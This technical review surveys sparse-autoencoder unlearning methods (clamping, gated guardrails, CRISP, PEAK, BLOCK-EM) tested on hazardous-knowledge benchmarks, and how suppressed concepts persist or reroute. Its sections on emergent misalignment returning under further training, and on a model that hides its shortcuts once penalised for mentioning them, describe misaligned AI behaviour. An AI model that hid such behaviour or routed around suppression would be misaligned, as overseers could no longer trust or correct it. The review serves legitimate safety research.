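They began with a single feature at layer 9 of 18 in Gemma-2B that was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. One WMDP question is what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The model assigned the correct answer, A, a probability above 99%.

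Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15 the model began to move towards option C, and at about −20 it chose C with a probability above 99%. Its score on the unrelated MMLU questions fell only when the clamp went beyond −30. Randomly chosen features that were active on the same question either had no effect or caused large side effects.

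On the bat question, the clamp changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders of the options. A model that had forgotten the answer and was guessing would score about the same, with about six orders right, but its confidence would be low. This model chose a wrong answer with near certainty. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between interventions that destroy the old information and those that replace it with new information. The confident choice of C looks more like replacement of the old information.

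Because one feature covers only a few questions, Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together, this time at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Clamping ten worked best. The clamp could lower the WMDP-Bio score about as far as RMU, but it did more damage to the MMLU answers and less to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. They concluded that the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve considerably.

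### Why a negative value works where zero fails

Part of the explanation is the size of the change. If a feature has an activation of 5, setting it to zero moves the model's state by 5 against the feature's direction, while clamping it to −20 moves it by 25. Muhamed and colleagues show that if the model's output responds linearly to the feature, with random variation of constant size, the expected change in the output is proportional to the square of this distance. Under those assumptions, the expected change from the negative clamp is 25 times that from zeroing. The linear assumption is doubtful for changes this large, but the calculation illustrates how much weaker zeroing is.

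Size does not explain why the model can do without the feature. The knowledge may be redundant, so that zeroing the feature leaves a remainder along its direction, as in the earlier example with two numbers, and a negative value cancels that remainder. Or the large push may simply disrupt the computation in the later layers. The direction of the push should matter if the knowledge is redundant, whereas a push of similar size in almost any direction should work if disruption is enough.

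Farrell and colleagues tested this with a control. Whenever a biology feature was active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. They had reason to suspect disruption because Arditi and Chughtai had argued in 2024 that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and overwriting the model's state with a large vector.

In Gemma-2-2B, the random control directions produced much less unlearning than the biology directions and did more damage to ordinary text, so the choice of direction mattered. In Gemma-2B, random directions worked as well as the biology directions. The two tests also used different SAEs, layers and ways of choosing features, so the models themselves may explain little of the difference. Even the Gemma-2-2B result does not show that the knowledge was removed, because pushing hard along a biology direction may just be an efficient way to disrupt answers about biology.

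As clamps get stronger, the relative size of the push depends less on how strongly the concept was present. Clamping to −20 pushes a feature with an activation of 5 down by 25, and one with an activation of 1 down by 21. At −500, the value used in the best later results, the pushes are 505 and 501. The concept's strength then has little effect, and the SAE's encoder in effect determines only whether the clamp adds a large, nearly constant vector.

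### A refusal feature in place of the biology features

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, almost completely separated the detector from the clamp. They used the version of Gemma-2-2B that Google had not trained for chat. Like Farrell and colleagues, they looked for features that were common in the forget set and rare in the retain set, but their retain set was safe biology texts, so the features had to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

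They had also noticed that SAE activations are rarely exactly zero, so a rule that clamps a feature whenever its activation is above zero intervenes too often. Their first method, Clamp Prime, raises this threshold slightly and clamps the five chosen features to −300. Their second, the refusal clamp, uses ten biology features only as triggers. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, labelled as representing refusal, to −500.

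| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The refusal clamp brought the model's score on hazardous knowledge closest to the 25% expected from guessing, but it also removed the most general knowledge, while RMU removed none. To combine the two results, Khoriaty and colleagues subtract 25 points for guessing from each score, then multiply the share of general knowledge kept by the share of hazardous knowledge lost. The refusal clamp gets 0.82 on this scale, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. These differences are so small that someone who cared slightly more about general knowledge would prefer RMU.

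The refusal clamp's success is more revealing because the clamp pushes the state along a single direction that supposedly has nothing to do with biology. The biology features, which are supposed to carry the knowledge, keep their normal activations at that layer. The clamp value is negative, so if the feature's label is right, the clamp pushes the model away from refusing, and the low score is hard to explain as refusal. Detecting the topic and then disturbing the model was enough to produce the lowest WMDP-Bio score in the comparison.

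### Dynamic SAE Guardrails and the gate

Muhamed and colleagues call their method Dynamic SAE Guardrails. A static clamp, such as the one Farrell and colleagues used, reacts to each token by itself, so a single word about disease in a history question can trigger it. The guardrail examines the whole text before it does anything:

1. Average each feature's squared activation over the forget set and over the retain set, and divide the first average by the second.
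2. Keep the features whose ratio is in the top 5%. Of these, select the 20 with the highest average on the forget set.
3. For each text in the retain set, calculate ρ, the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
4. Set a threshold that 95% of the retain texts do not exceed.
5. When a new text arrives, calculate its ρ. If ρ is above the threshold, clamp all the selected features to −500 at every token. Otherwise change nothing.

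Suppose the threshold is 10%. A 60-token question about viral vectors activates at least one selected feature on 24 tokens, so ρ is 40% and the clamp applies to the entire question. A question of the same length about the Black Death activates a selected feature on only three tokens, so ρ is 5% and the model answers without the clamp. A static clamp would have changed the model's state at those three tokens.

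The guardrail thus alters the model's activations less than a static clamp does on harmless text, and much more on text it flags, where it also clamps inactive features. Each feature's direction has length 1 in the paper's notation, so if the 20 directions were at right angles to one another, the combined push would have length at least 2,200 at every token.

They prove that this kind of threshold catches the largest possible share of dangerous texts for a given rate of false alarms, provided that a higher ρ never makes a text less likely to be dangerous. They also prove that the gate loses no coverage compared with a static clamp if no dangerous text has a ρ between zero and the threshold. Otherwise, the gate can miss a text that touches on the topic in only a few words, which could matter for a story that uses a single phrase to imply a belief.

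On the 522 questions that Gemma-2-2B originally got right in every order, the guardrail reduced accuracy to 29.64%, RMU to 50.00% and the static clamp to 59.22%. All three kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on 305 MMLU questions that Muhamed and colleagues had filtered in the same way. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, accuracy was 26.74% with the guardrail, 52.73% with the static clamp and 88.00% with RMU.

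The guarded model also scored 7.78 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, against 7.36 for the original. But general conversation seldom triggers the gate, so this score is weak evidence of what the model writes when the clamp is on. A low multiple-choice score can look like successful unlearning when the model is actually broken. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (Seo and Kim, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that used a training penalty instead of a clamp. Strong suppression left about 90% of 100 cybersecurity prompts with an empty reply, whether it targeted selected SAE directions or random ones.

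### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The experiments differ too much to justify ranking the refusal clamp's 27.2% above the guardrail's 29.64% or averaging the results for RMU.

| | Farrell and colleagues | Khoriaty and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model compared | Gemma-2-2B, chat version | Gemma-2-2B, base version | Gemma-2-2B, chat version |
| Biology questions counted | Those right in all 24 orders | All 1,273 | The 522 right in all 24 orders |
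| Score before unlearning | 100% by construction | 58.6% | 100% by construction |
| Retain set for choosing features | Wikipedia articles | Safe biology texts | Wikipedia articles |
| Retain set for RMU | Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia articles |
| Settings reported | A range of settings | Best combined score | Lowest WMDP score with at least 99% of MMLU kept |

Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing makes the scores more comparable. The refusal clamp and the guardrail then each leave about 6% of the original above-chance score. RMU leaves 19% in one experiment and 33% in the other, although the models are closely related. The corrected figures still come from different sets of questions, because the 522 questions are the ones the model answered correctly most reliably.

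The choice of retain set also affects the comparison with RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their clamp an advantage by using safe biology as the retain set when selecting its features, but Wikipedia when training RMU. RMU's training therefore did little to preserve ordinary biology knowledge, so they expect their results to be slightly biased towards the clamp on subjects related to biology, such as human ageing.

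The tuning rule may matter most. With 305 MMLU questions, keeping 99% means getting at most three wrong. An RMU setting that got four wrong but removed far more hazardous knowledge would be ineligible, whereas a gated method can easily meet the limit because it leaves most MMLU questions alone. Muhamed and colleagues did give RMU a fair search, trying 280 combinations of settings against 48 for the guardrail. They also report that the guardrail beat every rival at all levels of MMLU accuracy above 95%. But the gap between 29.64% and 50.00% is specific to the 99% limit. Researchers now use a similar limit to compare SAE designs. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a new type of SAE, reports how far negative clamping can lower the WMDP-Bio score while MMLU accuracy stays above 0.99.

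RMU's results on cybersecurity depend heavily on such choices. Muhamed and colleagues found that it performed far worse than the static clamp. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used the same chat model and found RMU the strongest of the existing methods, ahead of steering with an SAE feature. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU reduced the accuracy of a larger model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP questions to about 28%, close to guessing. Any claim that clamping beats RMU therefore needs to specify the model, the questions and the tuning rule.

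Wang and colleagues also compared six layers of a Gemma model and found that steering had the largest effect at layer 3 and less effect the deeper the layer. This fits both explanations of negative clamping. The model may recognise the topic in early layers, but steering there can also disrupt the most later layers.

### What the detector contributes

Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, and Muhamed and colleagues tested the parts of their guardrail separately. When they switched off the gate and clamped their features statically, strong clamps still removed the hazardous answers, but MMLU accuracy fell. With the gate on, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and the WMDP-Bio score was as low or lower, so the gate mainly helped by keeping the clamp from affecting other questions. Their way of choosing features also lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy, by about 8% on average compared with the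 older method at equal clamp strength.

The detector does not have to be specific to weapons. In another test, Muhamed and colleagues searched a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features, and tried several thresholds, without using a forget or retain set. This version also beat RMU and the static clamp on WMDP-Bio.

The result is impressive, but the test of side effects has a weakness. The MMLU questions in the biology experiment covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing. A gate that blocked nearly all of biology could pass this test, so a model with a good score might still be unable to help a student with genetics.

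Some evidence suggests the gate can make finer distinctions. Muhamed and colleagues also tested the guardrail on MUSE, a benchmark where the forget and retain sets are closely related. In one part, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels but remember a fan encyclopedia about them. The guardrail lowered the score for knowledge of the novels from 33.90 to 1.79, while the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. The model's ability to reproduce passages word for word fell by only 45%.

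In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues used a simple classifier instead of a clamp. They trained it on SAE activations to recognise when a model was producing text related to the forget set. When the classifier detects such text, their system, ARIA, makes the model reply "I don't know". On the cybersecurity questions, ARIA reduced two small models to 0.00% correct, compared with 28.18% and 25.67% for RMU, and MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.50 and 1.36 points.

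A score of zero is below chance, since a model that knew nothing about the subject would guess right a quarter of the time. The two models had also started at only 32.81% and 32.21%, so they had little knowledge of the subject to lose. Li and colleagues prove that the limit on how much forbidden knowledge ARIA reveals depends on how often the detector misses a relevant text, and that the limit on damage to other answers depends on how often it raises a false alarm. Neither limit depends on the knowledge inside the model.

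ARIA's false alarms also show that a detector may learn to respond to the style of an answer. Li and colleagues traced several of them to style features, including one that was active on confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the cybersecurity training examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues got similar results without an SAE in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (May 2026). Their gate instead uses a small separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. If a question is near the forget set, their method, GUARD-IT, rotates the main model's state away from the direction typical of that material without changing the state's length. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, compared with 28.20% for RMU, and MMLU accuracy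 was slightly higher than with RMU.

Their experiments also show that the gate protected the model's other abilities, while the rotation made it forget. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. As a control, they kept the gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. General ability was just as good as with the rotation, but the model still gave a high probability to the answers it was supposed to forget, and its forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the rotation. When they applied a single steering vector to every input without a gate, the smallest model lost all its measured general ability.

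TOFU also permits a stricter test, because experimenters can compare the model that is supposed to have forgotten the facts with one trained without them. A statistical test could not distinguish GUARD-IT's answers from those of the model trained without the facts when 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, but it could when the share was 5%. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like a clamp, leaves the weights unchanged and can be removed.

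### Better features instead of a better gate

Detecting whether a whole text concerns a topic is harder when the wanted and unwanted material look alike. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to improve the features themselves. They also used TOFU, where the questions about the authors to forget and the authors to keep have the same style and cover the same kinds of facts. They subtracted the contributions of selected features wherever they were active, with an adjustable strength. With an ordinary SAE, this substantially reduced the model's general usefulness along with its knowledge of the forgotten authors.

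They attribute this partly to how SAEs learn. If a model's state is a sum of unrelated components, the reconstruction loss is

L = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

where E_j is the average squared size of component j and C_j is the share of it that the SAE captures. Capturing 1% more of a large component reduces the loss far more than capturing 1% more of a small one. In the model they examined, the three strongest directions of the background had about 329 times the energy of the three strongest directions left in the forget texts after the background was taken out. The SAE gains little by giving such a small component its own feature. A particular character's mistaken belief might be a similarly small part of the state while the model reads a story.

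Their alternative, SCALPEL, trains the SAE with paraphrases of each fact. An extra loss term rewards the SAE for giving similar activations to texts about the same author and different activations to background text. A feature's selectivity is its average activation on the target divided by its average on the background. For the best five features per author, this ratio rose from about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE to 24.5 with SCALPEL.

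Across three small models, SCALPEL was competitive with RMU and Gradient Difference, which both change the weights, and it needed no separate gate. This is better evidence for clamping than the gated results, because SCALPEL acts through features that respond to the particular author. But SCALPEL required a labelled target and many paraphrases, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim to have erased anything from the weights. Other methods, such as CRISP, try to make the suppression permanent by training it into the model.

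## Training experiments that penalise features

A feature penalty changes the model's weights, so researchers cannot switch it off as they can a clamp. But training can lower the penalty by removing the concept from the model or by changing its representation to one that the SAE does not register. The penalised features look the same in both cases, so researchers need other measurements to tell which change occurred.

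### CRISP

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used a feature penalty to make two language models forget the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. For every feature, they counted the tokens that activated it in hazardous texts and in safe texts from the same field, and kept the features with the largest difference. They then dropped any feature whose total activation on the hazardous texts was less than three times its total on the safe ones. They repeated this at several layers. For biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting covered 13 layers, with at most 10 features in each.

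Training then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_unlearn + β L_retain + γ L_coherence

- L_unlearn is the average of a_i + λc over the tokens of hazardous text. Here a_i is the activation of a selected feature, c is the mean activation of all features on that token, and λ is a number the experimenter chooses.
- L_retain is the average of ‖h − h₀‖² on safe text, where h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, as in RMU.
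- L_coherence is the same distance at the last layer, measured on 20 harmless sentences about the field, such as an explanation of how vaccines work.

RMU pushes the whole state towards a random vector on hazardous text, while CRISP mainly lowers selected features. CRISP's penalty is not strictly confined to those features, because c includes every feature in the dictionary. CRISP trains only layers 3 to 9, although some of the penalised features are as late as layer 28. Those later features become less active because the layers before them pass on a different state.

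Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and tested the best one on questions they had held back.

| | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| with RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
| with CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
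| with RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| with CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

The questions on ordinary biology come from high-school and college exams and provide the close test of side effects that the guardrail experiment in the previous section lacked. On Llama, CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than RMU and less than a third as much ordinary biology. On Gemma, RMU removed slightly more of the target knowledge, but it lowered the ordinary biology score by 6.5 points, compared with less than one point for CRISP. The differences were smaller for cybersecurity, where CRISP removed more of the target knowledge on Llama but preserved slightly less of the model's computer science and general knowledge.

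Another language model graded fluency, which measures how well the models continue sentences about subjects such as genetics and infection. CRISP's score on Llama is better than RMU's but well below the original model's, so the coherence loss only partly protected the model's writing. Two of the features selected in Gemma also responded to subjects outside their labels. One labelled as being about flowers was also active on text about viral replication, and one labelled as being about financial crises was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Penalising such a feature could affect both of its subjects.

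The low exam scores do not show whether the knowledge is gone. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract it, and they acknowledge that some of it may remain, spread across the model's states. Using different topics, Suslik, Shafran and Geva later found in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) that brief retraining restored more than half of the accuracy CRISP had removed.

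### Penalties, direct edits and ablation during training

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar penalty to an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4. Its loss adds up the squared activations of the features to be suppressed and, as a second term, the squared changes in all the other features. The nudity test used a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found 582 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures and 6 after training.

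The researchers also tried three attacks that use specially constructed prompts to recover the concept. The attacks' average success rate fell from 96.52% to 5.63%. The two that did not use the model's weights succeeded in 0% and 0.80% of cases, but the one that used them still succeeded in 16.10%.

Both terms of PEAK's loss measure only SAE features, so neither would change if training moved part of the concept into the reconstruction error. CRISP's L_retain compares complete states, but only on safe text, so the error can also change on hazardous text without penalty. PEAK's low success rates suggest that prompts could recover little of the concept after training, but a probe might still be able to read some of it.

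An SAE can also provide training targets. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) suppress the features of an unwanted concept in the output of one block of an image generator, then train the block to reproduce the corrected outputs. The block learns to imitate a clamp, so any part of the concept that the clamp misses remains in the training targets.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that changes a model's weights without training. It takes the fixed vectors that neurons add to the model's state, runs them through an SAE, and finds those that strongly activate the features of the unwanted concept. It then sets those features to negative values, decodes the result, and writes the new vectors into the model. On Gemma-2-2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on the erased concepts to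 14.3% of its original level and kept 84.1% of the accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 21.8% and 77.2% for RMU.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, chooses features by the words that each one makes more or less likely, and they test the model with open questions. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the answer. Choosing features by their output words would also seriously limit a search for mind-modelling features. A feature for Tom's mistaken belief might help the model to answer "the bowl" without making any word about beliefs more likely, and the search would overlook it.

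Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes chosen directions from the model's state during training, rather than penalising them, so that the model cannot build on them as it learns a new task. After training, the model runs without the deletion. Ashuach and colleagues point out that the method is meant to prevent unintended generalisation from the new task, not to remove existing knowledge. If a company adapted a language model for customer service, the method might keep that training from strengthening the model's existing ability to represent beliefs, but it would probably leave most of that ability in place.

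### Silent features that still carry the concept

An SAE's encoder ignores weak signals, and a penalty on its activations ignores them too. Suppose a feature has the activation

a = ReLU(w · h − 1)

where h is the model's state, w is the feature's row in the encoder matrix, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Let x stand for w · h. If the penalty is μa, its gradient with respect to the state is μw when x is above 1, and zero when x is at most 1. Once x has fallen to 1 or below, the penalty no longer pushes it anywhere.

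Let x be 3.0 when a character in a story holds a false belief and 0.2 when no character does, and let w have length 1. For simplicity, suppose each training step acts directly on the state and lowers x by 0.3 whenever the gradient is not zero. After seven steps, the 3.0 has fallen to 0.9, which is below the threshold, so training stops. The 0.2 for stories without a false belief has not changed, because it was below the threshold from the start.

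| | False belief present | False belief absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x before training | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Activation before training | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| x after training | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Activation after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature is now inactive on every story and the penalty is zero. But a probe that checks whether x is above 0.55 can still identify every false belief. The model's later layers can do the same, because they receive h rather than the SAE's output. A later layer that gives this direction four times its previous weight recovers the original difference of 2.8.

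A squared penalty such as PEAK's leaves a slightly larger difference in this example, 0.8. Its gradient, 2μaw, shrinks along with the activation, so with small steps x approaches 1 from above and never crosses it. Some SAEs have no fixed threshold and keep only the k strongest features on each token. In these SAEs, a penalised feature becomes inactive as soon as k others are stronger, and from then on the penalty has no effect on it.

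This calculation shows that training can stop while the concept is still readable, but it doesn't show that training must stop there. The optimiser's momentum may push x lower, and the other losses also move the state. In a real model x would vary from text to text, and a difference of 0.7 is harder to detect amid that variation than a difference of 2.8.

A developer could avoid the threshold by penalising the difference in x between matched texts with and without the concept, which would also work on weak signals. The penalty would still cover only the direction w, and training could move the concept to another direction.

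### How a toy network loses a suppressed feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri's *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026) studied silent outputs in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 numbers into a state of 4 numbers, then tries to reconstruct the 16. Each of the 16 stands for one feature of the input, which is present 10% of the time. Because the state is so small, the features have to share directions, and in the main experiment the researchers placed two of them, A and B, in exactly opposite directions.

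After ordinary training, the researchers added a penalty on the network's B output but still trained it to reconstruct the other 15 features. This output is not an SAE feature, but it also passes through a ReLU, so it too can be zero while the ReLU's input still carries a signal.

The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In the false-belief example, the silent feature has an AUROC of 0.5 after training, while x still has an AUROC of 1.

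In the first version of the experiment, the encoder, which produces the four-number state, stayed fixed. Suppression lowered the AUROC of the B output to 0.505. The researchers then reset only the bias of the B output, a single number, to its value saved before suppression. This raised the average AUROC across 100 networks to 0.815. Recovery was partial. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

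The state still contained B because the fixed encoder could not remove it. The experiment showed that changing one number was enough to expose much of the signal. A control showed that a larger output alone is not evidence of recovery. When the researchers took the absolute value of the score underneath the ReLU, the B output grew, but its AUROC was only 0.159 because the network now produced a B output when only A was present. Someone trying to revive a suppressed belief feature would also need to check that it stays inactive on stories like the one about the bus schedule.

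When the encoder was also trained, at the same learning rate as the rest of the network, B almost disappeared. The vector that B adds to the state shrank from a length of 0.2000 to 0.0023, and resetting the bias no longer helped. The AUROC of a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the four numbers, fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so some trace of B remained. Adding a small amount of noise to the state reduced that probe's AUROC to 0.502.

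To find out why B had faded, Samanta and colleagues took the networks whose B output they had suppressed, let the encoder learn, and varied which outputs the loss included.

| Outputs that counted | Length of B's vector | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The other 15, with B present in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15, with B removed from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
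| B only, including the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

The penalty on B left most of its vector intact. Training on the other outputs nearly erased it, even though nothing in that loss mentioned B, because B was taking up space that the other features needed. In the experiment, B is statistically independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared state only disturbs their reconstruction. If v is the vector that B adds to the state, the average error of the other outputs is, under simplifying assumptions,

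L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction of the state. Any part of v that affects those outputs increases the error, so training shrinks it.

If B helps to predict the other features, the formula gains a term proportional to v, and the error is generally no longer lowest at v = 0. Samanta and colleagues note that training can then reward part of B's contribution. This is probably the case for mind-modelling. What people say and do depends on what they believe and want, so information about beliefs helps a language model to predict ordinary text about people. The pressure that removed B from the toy network would then tend to keep that information in the language model. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that unlearning in large models follows the same dynamics, and their theory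 covers only the independent case.

### Rerouting under longer training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a feature penalty in a language model whose training data favoured what the penalty was meant to suppress. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give incorrect financial advice, 40% of its answers to general test prompts were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model.

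They selected 20 features at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. Each had to pass a causal test, in which steering with the feature made the original model's answers worse and steering the other way made the misaligned model's answers better. For features that become more active as the model becomes misaligned, the penalty is

ReLU(a − a₀)²

where a is the feature's activation during training and a₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. For features that become less active, the signs are reversed. Unlike CRISP's penalty, this one costs nothing as long as the model uses the features no more than it did before.

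After one pass through the training data, a moderate penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 21%. A much stronger one reduced them to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When the researchers also froze all layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. Penalising the 20 features they had found with financial advice also worked for other training data, including bad legal and career advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six such datasets. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activation had changed, was less effective or did not work.

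With further passes through the data, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, the later layers might have rebuilt the behaviour after the penalised layer, or the model might have started using other directions at or before layer 20. The SAE still reconstructed the model's state well, which counts against the first explanation. Misalignment also returned when they froze the later layers, so its return did not depend on changes to those layers.

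Two further tests supported the third explanation. While the retrained model was writing, the researchers replaced its layer-20 state at each new token with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the information responsible for it had been passing through the penalised layer. They then searched for features again and found new ones at that layer that could also steer the behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower in another long training run. The model had apparently learned a different way to represent much the same thing.

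CRISP's training did not reward hazardous knowledge, so there was less pressure on its model to recover that knowledge in another way. Mind-modelling is closer to the BLOCK-EM case, because almost any further training on conversations or stories would reward it. A developer could repeat the search and extend the penalty each time the ability came back. The second search suggests this would help, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not establish how many rounds it would take, or whether the ability would stop coming back before the penalties damaged the rest of the model.

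A penalty on a model's written reasoning could fail in a partly similar way. If training penalises a model for discussing the shortcuts it takes, the model might stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

The analogy is limited because such a penalty acts on words, whereas a feature penalty changes the internal state from which the model computes its answers. In CRISP's case, this change made the model worse at answering hazardous questions.

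## Tests of what is left after a feature is suppressed

A model that answers wrongly after a clamp or a penalty may have lost the concept, or may still represent it without using it in the answer. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "deletion" for cases where a concept's representations are gone from every layer, and "suppression" for cases where they remain in the middle layers but no longer show in the output. Researchers distinguish the two in full-size models by training probes, restoring suppressed features, or briefly retraining the model. A known gap in standard clamping is that it passes the autoencoder's reconstruction error on unchanged.

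### What the reconstruction error carries

Researchers measure an SAE's reconstruction error in two ways. They calculate the share of the variance in the model's state that the SAE fails to reproduce, and they test how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the state. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. It lists how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, among the field's open problems.

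The share of variance can be very misleading. On a few tokens, some numbers in a model's state are enormous, and in many models these outliers put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors everywhere else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two parts. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share is

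U_total = w U_dominant + (1 − w) U_rest

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), and the SAE explains nearly all of that share (U_dominant is close to zero). The SAE leaves only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but this is 33% of the 0.112% that lies outside the dominant direction (U_rest). Across nine models, U_rest ranged from 11% to 33%. U_rest is the more relevant figure for mind-modelling, because a belief that changes from story to story is unlikely to lie along a direction whose variance comes mostly from a few outlying tokens.

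Some published SAEs largely avoid this problem. Delisle and Tan found that in the original Gemma Scope SAEs, which Muhamed and colleagues used for their guardrail, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2% to 5% larger than the total figure suggests. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice what the total figure suggests.

Enlarging the dictionary reduces the reconstruction error slowly. In GPT-2, an SAE with about 1,500 features failed to explain 17.6% of the variance outside the dominant direction, compared with 14.9% for one with about 3,000 features and 13.1% for one with about 6,000. Letting 128 features be active on each token instead of 64 helped more than doubling the dictionary did, lowering the error of the 3,000-feature SAE from 14.9% to 11.3%.

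Dropping the error and passing on only the reconstruction would close the gap, but it harms the model even before anyone clamps a feature. When Delisle and Tan did this at one layer, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose by 8% to 27% depending on the model. The increase was 9% for Gemma-2-2B, the model used in most of the clamping experiments. Clamping at several layers would probably do more damage.

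Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from the model's state could predict about half of the SAE's error, although the share varied between 15% and 72% across SAEs. They interpret the predictable part as containing features that the SAE has not learned yet. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. A better encoder barely reduced this part. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the later layers use what the SAE misses.

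A wider dictionary might therefore capture a belief that lies in the predictable part of the error, but probably not one in the rest. Training the SAE on more relevant text may help more. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than Google's general-purpose SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. An SAE trained on stories, negotiations and conversations might similarly capture more of a model's mind-modelling. None of these studies looked for beliefs in the error, though, and its size is a poor guide to whether it contains any, since an error of 1% might include where Tom thinks his keys are and an error of 30% might contain nothing about him.

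In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (June 2026), Cui, Shen and Yang reported that a deliberately optimised disturbance could restore suppressed answers while the clamped features stayed fixed, largely through the reconstruction error. The clamped features were therefore not the only possible route to the answers. But this does not show that a model would recover the behaviour unaided, since ordinary text may never produce a similar disturbance. The result is more worrying for a model that will be trained further, because training might teach it to use such a route, as happened in BLOCK-EM when training got around the penalty.

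### Reading the concept with a probe

To test whether a model still represents false beliefs, researchers label stories by whether a character is mistaken, record the model's states after the clamp, and train a classifier, called a probe, to recover the labels. They need to train the probe on clamped states, because the clamp may shift the states enough to make an earlier probe fail even if the labels are still recoverable. They also need to use states from a layer after the clamp. A clamp at layer 12 doesn't change earlier layers, so a probe at layer 5 would succeed however well the clamp worked.

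If the probe succeeds, the state contains enough information to work out who is mistaken, but the model may not use it. The state still represents the bowl, the drawer and Tom's absence, and a flexible probe could compute Tom's belief from these even if the model no longer does. Controls such as the bus schedule help to show whether the probe detects mistaken people or just outdated information.

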